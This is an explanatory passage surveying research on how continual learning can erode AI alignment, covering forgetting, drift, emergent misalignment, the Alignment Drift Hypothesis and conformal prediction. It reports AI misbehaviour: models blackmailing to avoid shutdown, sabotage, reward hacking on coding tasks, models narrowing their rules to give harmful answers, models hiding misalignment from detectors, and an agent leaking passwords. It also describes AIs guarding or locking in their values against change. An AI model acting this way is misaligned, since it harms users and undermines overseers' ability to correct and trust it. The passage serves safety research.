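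The note that led to the leak was the same at every memory length, so the agent's behaviour changed while the rule it followed did not. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Safety instructions may lose their influence as other text accumulates, and a long history of routine work with configurations and services may make handling passwords look normal. Their test can't separate the two because all the added material described this kind of routine work. Filler about an unrelated subject would test the first explanation by itself. No agent in any of the seven combinations pointed out that what it was doing was unsafe.

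## Later training that alters what earlier training taught

Someone can remove a bad rule from an agent's notes by finding the line and deleting it, but a neural network stores everything it learns in the same weights. One weight usually contributes to many answers, so an update meant for one task can change the answers to another.

### Two weights and two kinds of customer

Suppose a small network estimates how many minutes a refund request will take. It has one weight that applies to every refund and another that applies only if the customer is a business. So far it has learned only from businesses, whose refunds take 2 minutes, and both weights have ended up at 1. Now it trains on private customers, whose refunds take 3 minutes. Its estimate for them is 1, so the error is 2. The usual update is

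change in a weight = step size × error × input

where the input is 1 if the weight applies to the request and 0 if it doesn't. With a step size of 0.5, the refund weight rises from 1 to 2, then to 2.5, and so on towards 3. The estimates for private customers become right, but the estimate for businesses climbs from 2 towards 4, although their refunds still take 2 minutes.

The two tasks don't conflict, because weights of 3 and −1 would get both right. The network doesn't find these weights because training on private customers never changes the business weight. It does find them if training alternates between the two kinds of customer. After ten pairs of updates, the estimates are about 2.9 for private customers and 2 for businesses. Mixing old examples into new training in this way is called replay, or rehearsal.

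In a network this simple, the side effect is easy to work out in advance:

change in the business estimate = step size × error on the private customer × number of weights they share

For the first update, this is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1. In a large network, the last factor becomes the overlap between the weight changes that the two tasks require. That overlap shifts as the weights move, so the calculation is reliable only for small steps.

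*In-Cell Learning* (2026) measured forgetting in a language model that learned 3,000 facts in six successive batches. In the version with rehearsal, half of the training on each later batch went to earlier material. The table shows the share of each batch that the model could recall.

| Batch | No rehearsal, just after learning | No rehearsal, at the end | Rehearsal, just after learning | Rehearsal, at the end |
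|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 10.6% | 54.8% | 46.5% |
| 2 | 45.8% | 10.8% | 38.1% | 38.4% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 11.9% | 33.6% | 32.7% |
| 4 | 26.2% | 11.4% | 30.5% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 12.8% | 23.7% | 21.9% |
| 6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Average | | 12.6% | | 31.0% |

Rehearsal prevented most of the forgetting, but the model still learned each new batch less well than the one before. A model trained on all 3,000 facts at once recalled 61.2% of them.

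### Drift that leaves behaviour alone

Continued learning can also change how a network works internally without changing what it does. Neuroscientists first noticed this in animals, where the responses of individual neurons gradually changed over weeks or months while the animals' performance stayed the same. They call this *representational drift*.

Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, shows that stimuli a learner ignores can cause its representations to drift. The simplest network in the study compresses 50 inputs into 30 outputs by learning to keep the 30 directions in which its data vary most and ignore the other 20. Many sets of weights do this equally well, because rotating all the outputs together loses no information. With two outputs, for example, one stimulus might produce (1, 0) and another (0, 1). After a quarter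 turn, they produce (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The two are as easy to tell apart as before, but a detector that used the first output to recognise the first stimulus no longer works.

Once the network has learned its task, an input that lies entirely in the relevant directions causes no update, because there is no error to correct. An entirely irrelevant input causes none either, because the output is zero. Most inputs have both relevant and irrelevant parts, and they cause an update proportional to the product of the two, which pushes the weights slightly off a good solution. Later updates bring the weights back to a slightly different good solution, so over time they drift among solutions that work equally well.

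If the relevant directions all have a variance of 1 and the k irrelevant ones a variance of λ, Pashakhanloo's formula for how fast any two outputs rotate into each other reduces to

drift rate = (step size)³ × k × λ² ÷ (8 × (1 − λ))

Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore makes the drift about five times as fast, and going from 20 irrelevant directions to 50 makes it two and a half times as fast. Halving the step size slows it to an eighth of its speed, and removing the irrelevant variation stops this kind of drift.

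Three other small networks, with different learning rules, also drifted faster when the irrelevant inputs varied more. This shows that irrelevant inputs can cause drift, but not that they do so in brains, where random changes in the connections between neurons could have a similar effect. Pashakhanloo shows that the two causes would produce different patterns of drift, so experimenters could in principle tell them apart.

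Drift of this kind would matter to anyone who monitors an AI model's internal activity. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such monitoring is becoming more urgent because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. If a model keeps learning, its monitor may need refitting even when the model's answers haven't changed.

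### Harmless data and lost refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless data could weaken its refusal of harmful requests. This may happen because the new task and refusals depend on the same weights. If none of the new examples call for a refusal, training doesn't correct changes to those weights that make refusals less likely.

Further training can also weaken safeguards that a model learned early. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that learned a consistent, well-behaved character from the start of training. They resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) better than comparison models trained on matched data. Continued training removed many of the benefits of this early training, but the models kept their advantage in value judgements.

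The effect also depends on the training method and on what researchers measure. *Objective Matters* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy after training it on school maths problems. Most shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. Two training methods produced almost no shift, and one of these penalises the model for moving away from its original answers. A model's scores on these traits could stay the same even if it had stopped refusing harmful requests.

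Models that write their own training data can also become less safe. Shao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models for 200 steps with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them. They tested the models on harmful requests every 10 steps, and the share of safe responses trended downwards throughout the run. The researchers conclude that the decline is cumulative, but 200 steps can't show whether it would eventually level off. One of the two was a base model, which hadn't been trained to act as a chat assistant, so it probably refused fewer harmful requests to begin with than a commercial product would.

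Shao and colleagues saw a clearer loss in SEAgent, a computer-use agent that practises on the steps where it recently failed. Before this practice it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. The practice selected for finishing tasks, so it did not favour refusals.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In the cases above, models lost a habit that the new data didn't exercise, but training can also give a model a habit that extends far beyond the new data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

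One explanation is that a model learns about many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and the easiest way to fit examples of bad behaviour may be to move towards a character who behaves badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a test of this on a 32-billion-parameter model. Removing the pattern of internal activity associated with such a character cut the rate of misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random pattern had no such effect. This is good evidence that the character is part of the cause, though nearly half of the misalignment remained.

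Other results limit this explanation. The same paper cites Drake and Eberstadt, who trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code in two ways. The model moved towards the bad character when they used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, but not when they trained all the weights on the same data.

Trying to keep a model away from the bad character during training can backfire. In one experiment, researchers subtracted the character's pattern from the model's internal activity while it trained, and broad misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. The weights may have learned to compensate for the subtraction. If fitting the data requires a shift of 5 units towards the bad character and the researchers subtract 3, the weights have to learn a shift of 8, and all 8 remain once the subtraction stops. By the same logic, adding 3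 during training would leave the weights only 2 to learn. But the experiment used a single training run for each condition, on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on medical examples, so the result may not hold for other models or data.

Emergent misalignment can be hard to reverse. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that fixes made by later fine-tuning did not carry over beyond chat-like situations. It also cites Ji and colleagues, who found that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in the initial training on large amounts of text is much more robust. If the bad character comes from that initial training, this could help explain why later fine-tuning corrects only part of the problem.

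### Good training that carries over

Developers want good behaviour to spread as readily as bad. In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

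| Training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with answers that explain the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the model never faces a dilemma itself and uses no tools, yet 3 million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. A model drafted each reply, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

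Training on near-copies also made the tests less useful, because a fixed test is informative only if the model has never learned from it. The training lowered misbehaviour scores on the tests but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such data, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

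Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was not a hard test of whether the improvement would last. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training environments reward cheating.

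Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' work partly fits this account. Their near-copies are an example of narrow training, and they tried many versions of their data before finding methods that carried over.

Results from other laboratories are mixed. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text with different amounts of discussion about AI, and found that such discussion contributes to misalignment. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents from that study made an OpenAI model worse on questions similar to the documents. The effect mostly disappeared after the model learned to reason at length, and it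 did not carry over to realistic chats or agent tasks. Documents about well-behaved AIs made no substantial difference there either. A developer who hopes to protect a model with good documents should therefore retest it after each later stage of training.

### When later rewards oppose the earlier lesson

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the harder case, in which later rewards contradict what the model has learned. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Then they rewarded it for answering harmful requests reworded as maths problems.

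| | Harmful answers after 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82% | about the same |
| Constitution-trained model | 60% | about the same as the original |
| Constitution-trained model, still partly rewarded for following the constitution | lower than 60% | 65% |

Before training with the opposing rewards, the original model gave harmful answers to 8% of the reworded requests. The constitution delayed the shift toward harmful answers but did not prevent it. A version trained without the rule against harm took about as long to shift, so the delay probably doesn't come from that rule.

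The constitution-trained models could still recall their rules and reason about them, but they interpreted the rules more and more narrowly. In 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% of the original model's, they reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade knife was only a small weapon. Reminding the constitution-trained models of their constitution left their refusal rate far below its earlier level.

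Some effects of the constitution training lasted after Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for cheating in coding environments. The constitution-trained models learned to cheat on held-out coding tasks, as the original model had, but they still cheated less than the original on written tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by counting grateful phrases.

### Repeating the old lessons

Skills fade when later training doesn't use them, but mixing in a small amount of the earlier material can be enough to prevent this. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a model that had practised on the same worked solutions many times. When it trained on something else, it lost 13.1 percentage points more of its skill than a model that had practised less repetitively. When its own earlier training texts made up 6.25% of each batch in the later training, the extra loss was 1.1 points,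 indistinguishable from zero.

The effect of later training also depends on what developers repeat and when. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that teaching models better behaviour in tests like Anthropic's lowered their scores on hard science questions. Mixing in general model-written answers from the start preserved both the science scores and the good behaviour. Adding the same answers only afterwards restored the scores but weakened the behaviour. This late replay was in effect another round of training, and it contained nothing about the good behaviour. The two results come from separate runs, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

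*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a small amount of character training before each release of a model that updates every day. Khursheed and colleagues' mixed rewards are the closest test of this among these experiments, and they slowed the unwanted change but didn't stop it. The mixture also had no effect on cheating in the coding environments. Repeating earlier training seems to work well when new training merely omits an old lesson, but much less well when new training rewards breaking it. Retraining on users' reactions can omit old lessons or reward breaking them.

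### Which data forecast a side effect

Developers cannot reliably predict whether new training will change a behaviour from how closely the data resemble it. Training models on insecure code also changed how they behaved in conversations about other subjects. Training Claude on 3 million tokens of advice improved its conduct as much as training it on 85 million tokens that closely resembled the target behaviour.

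A better guide may be the size of the change each example would make to the model's weights, measured by its gradient. In the refund example, a private customer's refund that took 1 minute would cause no change, while one that took 3 minutes would change the shared weight a lot. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) tested this by leaving out the examples with the largest gradients while fine-tuning models on a series of tasks. This preserved safe behaviour well in Qwen models and modestly in Llama 3.1. The benefit persisted across different task orders and safety tests, but the method required 51% more computation. The weaker result on Llama suggests that a forecast fitted to one family of models may not work for another.

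The effect of later training depends on the training method as well as the data. Training on the same insecure code had different effects with low-rank adaptation than with full training. In *Shared SFT Lessons*, harmless later training eroded a learned behaviour more when it continued to adjust the same small add-on than when it started a fresh one or trained all the weights.

Examples that show where a new behaviour should stop may help to contain it. Khursheed and colleagues penalised harmful answers to requests in their original wording, and the harmful answers remained mostly confined to the maths problems. They became somewhat more common for requests reworded as code, and barely more common for requests reworded as stories or left unchanged. But the experiment had no version without the penalty, so it doesn't show how far the behaviour would otherwise have spread.

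Another drawback of leaving out the examples with the largest gradients is that the model often has the most to learn from them. In the refund example, the filter would remove the private customers first, and the network would keep estimating their refunds at 1 minute.

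## The hypothesis that aligned AI drifts into misalignment

The refund network's estimate for businesses drifted because it shared a weight with the estimate for private customers. Some researchers ask whether the same could happen to a system's values. They call an AI system *aligned* if it has the goals and values its developers intended, and *misaligned* if it doesn't. A value such as honesty is a learned rule that applies in nearly every situation, so a small change to it could affect almost everything the system does.

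### Whether values protect themselves

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, calls this the alignment stability problem. Most proposals for aligning advanced AI address how to give a system good goals, and few address how to keep them good through years of learning. Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory and memory changes alignment* (2025) describes how a new belief could alter a value without changing its wording. An assistant that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that some animals or AI systems are people too. If it remembers that conclusion, it will apply the same three values very differently.

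One reason for hope is that a capable AI might protect its own values from drift. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Alex Turner imagines an AI that developers train to value diamonds, a simple substitute for human values. In his account, the AI's motives are separate "shards" that grow stronger when acting on them brings reward, so its values drift when rewards shift the balance between shards. Once the AI can predict how training will change it, it has a reason to avoid such shifts.

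Suppose one job would earn the AI 120 diamonds this year but weaken its interest in them, so that it earned only 50 a year for the next ten years. Another job would earn 100 this year and leave its values unchanged, so that it kept earning 100 a year. Over the eleven years, the first job yields 620 diamonds and the second 1,100. The AI rejects the first job because it yields fewer diamonds, so it doesn't need a separate desire to stay the same.

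The argument holds only if diamonds are the AI's main motive by the time it can make such predictions. Turner also expects rewards to keep strengthening a motive to seek power, since power helps with most tasks. The AI would have to guard against that too, perhaps with tripwires that restore an earlier checkpoint if its values shift too far. Turner leaves open what happens when the AI's picture of the world changes. For example, an AI that thought it was a single robot might learn that it runs on a server farm, and it would then be unclear what "being near diamonds" meant.

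Herd objects that a dominant value might block sudden changes but still allow slow ones, and that it doesn't explain how a system with several important goals would keep them in balance. An agent can reject only the changes it foresees. Suppose each update weakens a value by 0.1%, and the agent can't predict changes smaller than 1%. It will accept every update, and after 1,000 updates the value will have 37% of its original strength. As with Composer's edit rate, a tripwire would catch this only if it compared the agent with a much earlier checkpoint.

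### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) propose the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that an AI system that starts out aligned will usually become misaligned if developers modify it enough times. According to the hypothesis, this happens even if they favour modifications that score well on tests of alignment, when those tests are unreliable and never change. A modification can be a round of training or a growing memory. The second part makes the claim stronger, because it covers developers who keep testing a system for misalignment and correcting what they find, as long as their tests are imperfect and stay the same.

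The first argument for the hypothesis is an analogy with entropy. A warm pot in a cold room is in an unusual state, and the random motion of molecules spreads its heat through the room. An aligned system is also in an unusual state, so random changes to its weights or memory should tend to make it less aligned. Developers can keep selecting for alignment, as a burner keeps the pot warm, but any fixed test may become less effective, as a burner stops heating when its gas runs out. Fixed reward models have the same weakness. For example, Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye" to earn hearts. Researchers therefore limit how long they train against a fixed reward model.

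Clymer and colleagues then raise a serious objection to their own argument. Developers will correct any misalignment they can see, so a system can only drift into misalignment that stays hidden. But a system with bad goals that passes every test is in an unusual state, just as an aligned system is. The entropy analogy alone therefore gives no reason to expect drift from alignment to hidden misalignment rather than the reverse.

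The counting argument tries to supply the reason. It makes three claims about the possible settings of a network's weights:

1. Far more settings produce hidden misalignment than alignment.
2. Training can move from one kind to the other without passing through settings that perform badly.
3. After enough training, a model is more likely to end up in a larger region, wherever it started.

The hypothesis can be illustrated with a map of 100 connected squares, 10 aligned and 90 covertly misaligned. A model moves at random between neighbouring squares and is as likely to cross any border in one direction as in the other. In the long run it will spend 10% of its time on aligned squares, even if it started on one. If the numbers were reversed, it would spend 90% of its time there. If no path connected the two regions, it would stay in the one where it began. The conclusion therefore depends on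 the claims that misaligned states outnumber aligned ones and that a path connects them, and Clymer and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested these claims.

### Evidence for and against

Some evidence suggests that AI systems drift when nobody selects for alignment. Clymer and colleagues cite *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, for the finding that agents can drift from the goals people give them during a task, without retraining. They also point out that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. To support the claim that fixed tests become less reliable, they cite Cundy and colleagues, who found that training a model against a lie detector makes the detector less effective. Anthropic's account of Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that alignment training may have taught the model to hide misalignment better.

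Other evidence counts against the hypothesis. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, was not trained to be harmless or honest, so under the hypothesis it should have been much more likely than other models to have consistently bad goals, but its written reasoning looked mostly benign. Most misbehaviour that researchers have seen also resembles characters from the model's initial training text or behaviour that later training rewarded, rather than a new goal acquired by chance.

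Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the first half of the hypothesis. They trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on ordinary instruction-following examples, which neither rewarded nor penalised aligned behaviour. They then gave it dilemmas, such as whether to mislead legislators about a law requiring an off-switch for AI. Its answers barely changed. When they did the same with GPT-4o mini, misaligned answers became more common and then less common, which doesn't fit steady drift. They could not explain the difference between the models.

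Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false of the AI agents of late 2025, and that in general it will probably turn out either wrong or harmless. They leave open that more capable systems might fit it better. A reader who commented on their post went further, arguing that random damage to a model's fine-tuning should make it behave more like the raw model underneath, which would produce incoherent bad behaviour but not a coherent bad goal. The reader added that if a system acquires such a goal because its training rewarded finishing tasks regardless of the consequences, the reward is the cause and "drift" is the wrong word.

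### A population of 10,000 agents

Even if the hypothesis is true, drift could be too slow to matter. To see how fast it might go, Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents that all start out aligned. Each agent has a fixed probability of becoming misaligned at any step, and it is either detectable or undetectable. Every step has three parts:

1. Each aligned agent becomes misaligned with its own drift probability.
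2. The developers remove every misaligned agent that is detectable.
3. New aligned agents replace them, with traits drawn from the current population.

An undetectable agent that becomes misaligned stays for good, so the group of such agents can only grow. But it grew surprisingly slowly, with the aligned share falling in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

The reason is that agents that drift quickly disappear early. An agent with a drift probability of 0.5 has only a 0.4% chance of still being aligned after eight steps, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a 92% chance. Suppose the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent with probability p is still aligned after t steps with probability (1 − p)^t, so the average drift probability among those still aligned is

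∫ p(1 − p)^t dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^t dp = 1/(t + 2)

This average is 0.1 after 8 steps and 0.01 after 98. These values stay the same if replacements copy only agents that are still aligned, because copying doesn't change the mix.

The share of aligned agents that drift at step t is therefore about 1/t, and adding up 1/t over many steps gives roughly the logarithm of t. The sum is about 2.3 from step 10 to step 100, and about 2.3 again from step 100 to step 1,000. If 2% of agents are undetectable, each stretch adds undetected misaligned agents equal to about 2% × 2.3 = 4.6% of the agents still aligned, even though the second stretch is ten times as long.

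The result changes if the starting population has few slow drifters. The table shows the expected number of hidden misaligned agents out of 10,000 in this simplified version, where 2% of agents are undetectable.

| Starting drift probabilities | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 400 | 810 | 1,220 |
| Slow drifters scarce (numbers rise in proportion to drift probability) | 620 | 1,380 | 2,130 |
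| Spread evenly from 0.1 to 1 | 550 | 2,410 | 8,800 |

In the second row, the average drift probability falls as 2/(t + 3), so hidden misalignment grows about twice as fast, but still only logarithmically. Clymer and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they started from a population with fewer slow drifters. In the third row, no agent has a drift probability below 0.1, so removing fast drifters can't bring the average below that. At least 0.2% of the remaining aligned agents therefore become misaligned without being detected at each step, and by step 1,000 nearly nine in ten agents are misaligned.

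How long this takes in practice depends on the length of a step. At Cursor's pace of one retraining cycle every five hours, 1,000 steps would take about seven months. The slowdown also requires each agent to have a fixed drift probability that its copies inherit. A real agent that has been stable while answering email might drift much faster once it gets a larger memory or a different job, and no one could tell this from its record.

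Developers can also change the tests, although the hypothesis assumes they don't. Clymer and colleagues therefore see a race between drift and better detection. Models may learn to recognise tests and even to mislead tools that read their internal activity, and longer memories may speed up drift. But AI systems can do much of the work of improving detection.

### When the measure itself becomes biased

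In the population model, the tests stay equally good throughout. A second model by Clymer and colleagues shows how training can make them worse. It has four variables: the system's capability, its alignment, and the bias and noise of a detector that measures alignment. Training raises capability and the detector's reading, which can't exceed 100%. Occasionally, a small random change lowers alignment.

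The detector's reading is alignment plus bias, so a system that is 80% aligned with a bias of 10% reads as 90% aligned. Training can raise the reading by increasing either one. Suppose a nudge lowers alignment from 100% to 90%, and training then restores the reading to 100% by adding 5 points to each. Alignment is now 95% and bias is 5%. After another 10-point nudge and correction, they are 90% and 10%. Each correction repairs only half of the damage, so after 20 rounds alignment is zero and the reading is still 100%.

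Noise adds to the problem because the detector sometimes reports misalignment in a fully aligned system, and training then reduces these false alarms partly by raising the bias. Random errors in the other direction don't cancel this out, because the detector's alignment reading can't go above 100%.

This drift stops before alignment reaches zero if fooling the detector also makes the model less capable. For example, a lie detector might rely on internal patterns that the model also needs to write code, so distorting them would make its code worse. When Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for bias, alignment no longer fell to zero. Developers would therefore do best with detectors that a model can't fool without losing ability, but nobody knows how much ability real models would lose.

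### Values that become simpler

Values could also change through reasoning, without any random nudges. Richard Ngo (2023) describes this in *Value systematization*, his term for an agent coming to treat several of its values as special cases of one simpler, broader value. His clearest example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake may then decide that it matters only as a means to welfare, and start lying when a lie seems to help.

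How far this goes depends on the balance between simplicity and what Ngo calls conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values. An AI might start with obedience, curiosity, honesty and an interest in gaining tools or resources. If curiosity and the interest in tools or resources merged into "gain power over the world", the result could be dangerous. But obedience and ordinary morality might merge into "do what people would have wanted in an ideal setting", which could be an improvement. Ngo thinks such changes would be hard to predict or detect.

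He also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which a broad value narrows. If an AI that values resources trains only in settings where the resource is money, its value may shrink to acquiring money. This could work against hidden misalignment. If a model behaves well only to further a secret goal, and that goal rarely affects what it does, training would not reward keeping the goal, and the model might lose it.

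One reader objected that an agent has no reason to replace its values with a simpler one. If it cares about X, Y and Z, it can use a simpler value W as a shortcut for planning, but it should still check its plans against X, Y and Z. The reader thought people who forget the difference are making a mistake that a better-designed agent would avoid. Ngo replies that X, Y and Z often have no clear meaning where they conflict. For example, an assistant that values both honesty and kindness can't satisfy both when a grieving owner asks whether a pet suffered. A simpler value would resolve the conflict, so an agent that tries to make sense of its own thinking has a reason to adopt it. Ngo accepts that the idea is very speculative, and that people feel little urge to systematise outside morality, since few feel a need for a unified theory of their taste in food.

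### Why memory makes reflection last

Until recently, a language model that reached a new conclusion about its goals lost it when the conversation ended. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, including Herd (2026), considers what changes when agents can remember. Its third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, gives several reasons to expect agents to reflect on their goals. Their goals may conflict, people's wishes may be unclear in some situations, and a new view of something like consciousness could change what seems valuable. Some developers also encourage reflection. Anthropic, for instance, hopes that Claude will examine its core values and come to endorse them.

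With persistent memory, a rare conclusion can have a lasting effect. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each have 100 conversations a day, and in one conversation in 10,000 the agent decides that one of its goals means something different from what its developers intended. Without memory, this affects only the ten conversations a day in which it happens. If the copies share a memory, each of these conclusions can influence every later conversation. The post also reports Alex Mallen's argument that values aimed at gaining long-term influence are especially likely to spread through memory, because an agent with such values has a motive to pass them on.

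*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), by Herd, adds that reflection could also lock in the resulting goals. An agent with several goals will notice that they compete for its time and that it might later neglect the most important ones. This gives it a reason to rank them and make sure it keeps to the ranking later. Herd once hoped this would preserve the good goals developers had given the agent, but now thinks that unlikely by default, because the agent would first want to know what its goals really are and might reinterpret them before locking them in.

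Direct evidence is scarce. In September 2025, Herd knew of no experiment on how extended reasoning affects a model's goals. Herd reported that in a test conversation, Claude Opus 4.1 came up on its own with the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. Many reports also described ChatGPT conversations in which the model claimed to be conscious and to want to survive. These cases show that such thoughts can occur, but not that they last or affect a model's behavior. If agents store their memories as text, developers can at least look for such conclusions and remove them. The conclusions may come back, though, as deleted rules can.

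### Learning or corruption

If an AI's values change, its developers need to know whether the change is an improvement, which measuring stability alone can't show. Someone who takes an anger-management course changes for the better, and a safeguard that detected the change and restored their old character would undo the benefit.

A similar question arises for beliefs. Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner changes its beliefs only when it observes something for certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a looser theory, radical probabilism, in which beliefs can also change in response to uncertain evidence. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, extends this to changes that come from thinking for longer. A reasoner that changes its beliefs this way must be able to tell which of its future beliefs to trust.

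Suppose someone who thinks a supplier is 30% likely to be dishonest plans to check its accounts. They expect a 20% chance of ending up 90% sure of dishonesty and an 80% chance of ending up 15% sure. On average, their future belief is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%, the same as now, and they should trust whichever belief they end up with. Now suppose they are instead about to take a pill that makes people 90% sure that every supplier is dishonest. They know in advance that their belief will rise, and that the rise won't be evidence about the supplier.

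Demski answers that a radical probabilist trusts their future beliefs only if those beliefs come from a process they regard as sound, and has no reason to trust the results of anything that disrupts it. A logical inductor, the idealised reasoner whose prices nobody can exploit, comes to trust its own future beliefs in this way. It trusts what its algorithm would conclude, which may differ from what its computer outputs tomorrow if a cosmic ray damages the memory. Demski concedes that this is an interpretation of the axioms, which don't define a sound process.

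An AI's values are harder to judge in this way than its beliefs. If an assistant could foresee that a year of sales work would make it less honest, whatever it learned about honesty, it would have some reason to treat the change as corruption. But a predictable change can also be good, as with the anger-management course. According to Demski, logical inductors with different starting points come to trust each other on questions where they get enough feedback, but they don't necessarily do so on questions that no proof can settle. Whether honesty matters for its own sake seems closer to the second kind of question, because no later observation will show that an assistant was wrong to stop caring about it.

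The assistant's own opinion is a poor guide too, since an assistant that has come to value honesty less will probably approve of the change. Its developers could instead ask what caused the change. GPT-4o's flattery came from rewards for pleasing users, whether or not the flattery was good for them. If an assistant instead changed its approach after reading that its reassurances delayed people's medical care, its developers could check whether that was true.

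## What can be promised about a system that keeps learning

A developer who can't foresee how an assistant's values will change may still be able to promise something narrower. For example, statisticians can guarantee a limit on how often a system's predictions will miss, whatever data arrive. Regulators instead ask a company to commit to what it will check before it changes a product.

### A miss rate that holds for any data

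Suppose a company uses a model to predict how many minutes each refund will take, and wants a range around each prediction that contains the true time in 90% of cases. *Conformal prediction* builds this range from the model's past errors. The company takes 99 refunds that the model didn't train on, sorts the model's errors on them by size, and uses the 90th smallest as the margin on either side of each new prediction. If the next refund comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the margin. This works for any model, though a poor one gives wide margins.

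The reasoning fails if the refunds change. A new approval step might add ten minutes to each one, and the old margin would then miss most of them. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by adjusting one number, which I will call the setting, after every prediction:

new setting = old setting + g × (a − miss)

Here a is the target miss rate, g is the step size, and "miss" is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. A lower setting means a wider range, since a setting of 0.1 gives a margin that would have covered 90% of recent errors and a setting of 0.05 gives one that would have covered 95%. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers the setting by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005, so one miss offsets nine hits.

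The guarantee comes from adding up the steps. After T predictions, the setting has moved by g × (a × T − number of misses). If it falls below 0, the method gives a range that includes every possible value, so the next prediction must be a hit and the setting rises. If it goes above 1, the range is empty, so the next prediction must miss and the setting falls. Each step is smaller than g, so the setting always stays between −g and 1 + g. If it starts at a, it can never be further than max(a, 1 − a) + g from where it began. Dividing by g × T gives

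distance between the actual miss rate and a ≤ (max(a, 1 − a) + g) ÷ (g × T)

With a = 0.1, g = 0.005 and T = 10,000, the right-hand side is 0.905 ÷ 50, or about 0.018, so the miss rate must lie between 8.2% and 11.8%. The same argument gives a tighter upper limit. Because the setting starts at 0.1 and can't fall below −0.005, the miss rate can exceed the target by at most 0.105 ÷ 50, or about 0.2 percentage points.

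| Predictions so far | Lowest possible miss rate | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 12.1% |
| 10,000 | 8.2% | 10.2% |
| 100,000 | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The guarantee holds wherever the data come from, even if the data are uncontrolled or the predictions influence the outcomes, as in a feedback loop.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of daily swings in share prices. They refitted the forecasting model daily to the previous 1,250 trading days, about five years, and compared their method with one that kept the setting at 0.1. The fixed setting failed badly on Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's miss rate over two-year windows varied no more than chance would explain. They chose to show four stocks because the fixed setting clearly failed on them, but they found the adaptive method did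 well on all 12 they examined.

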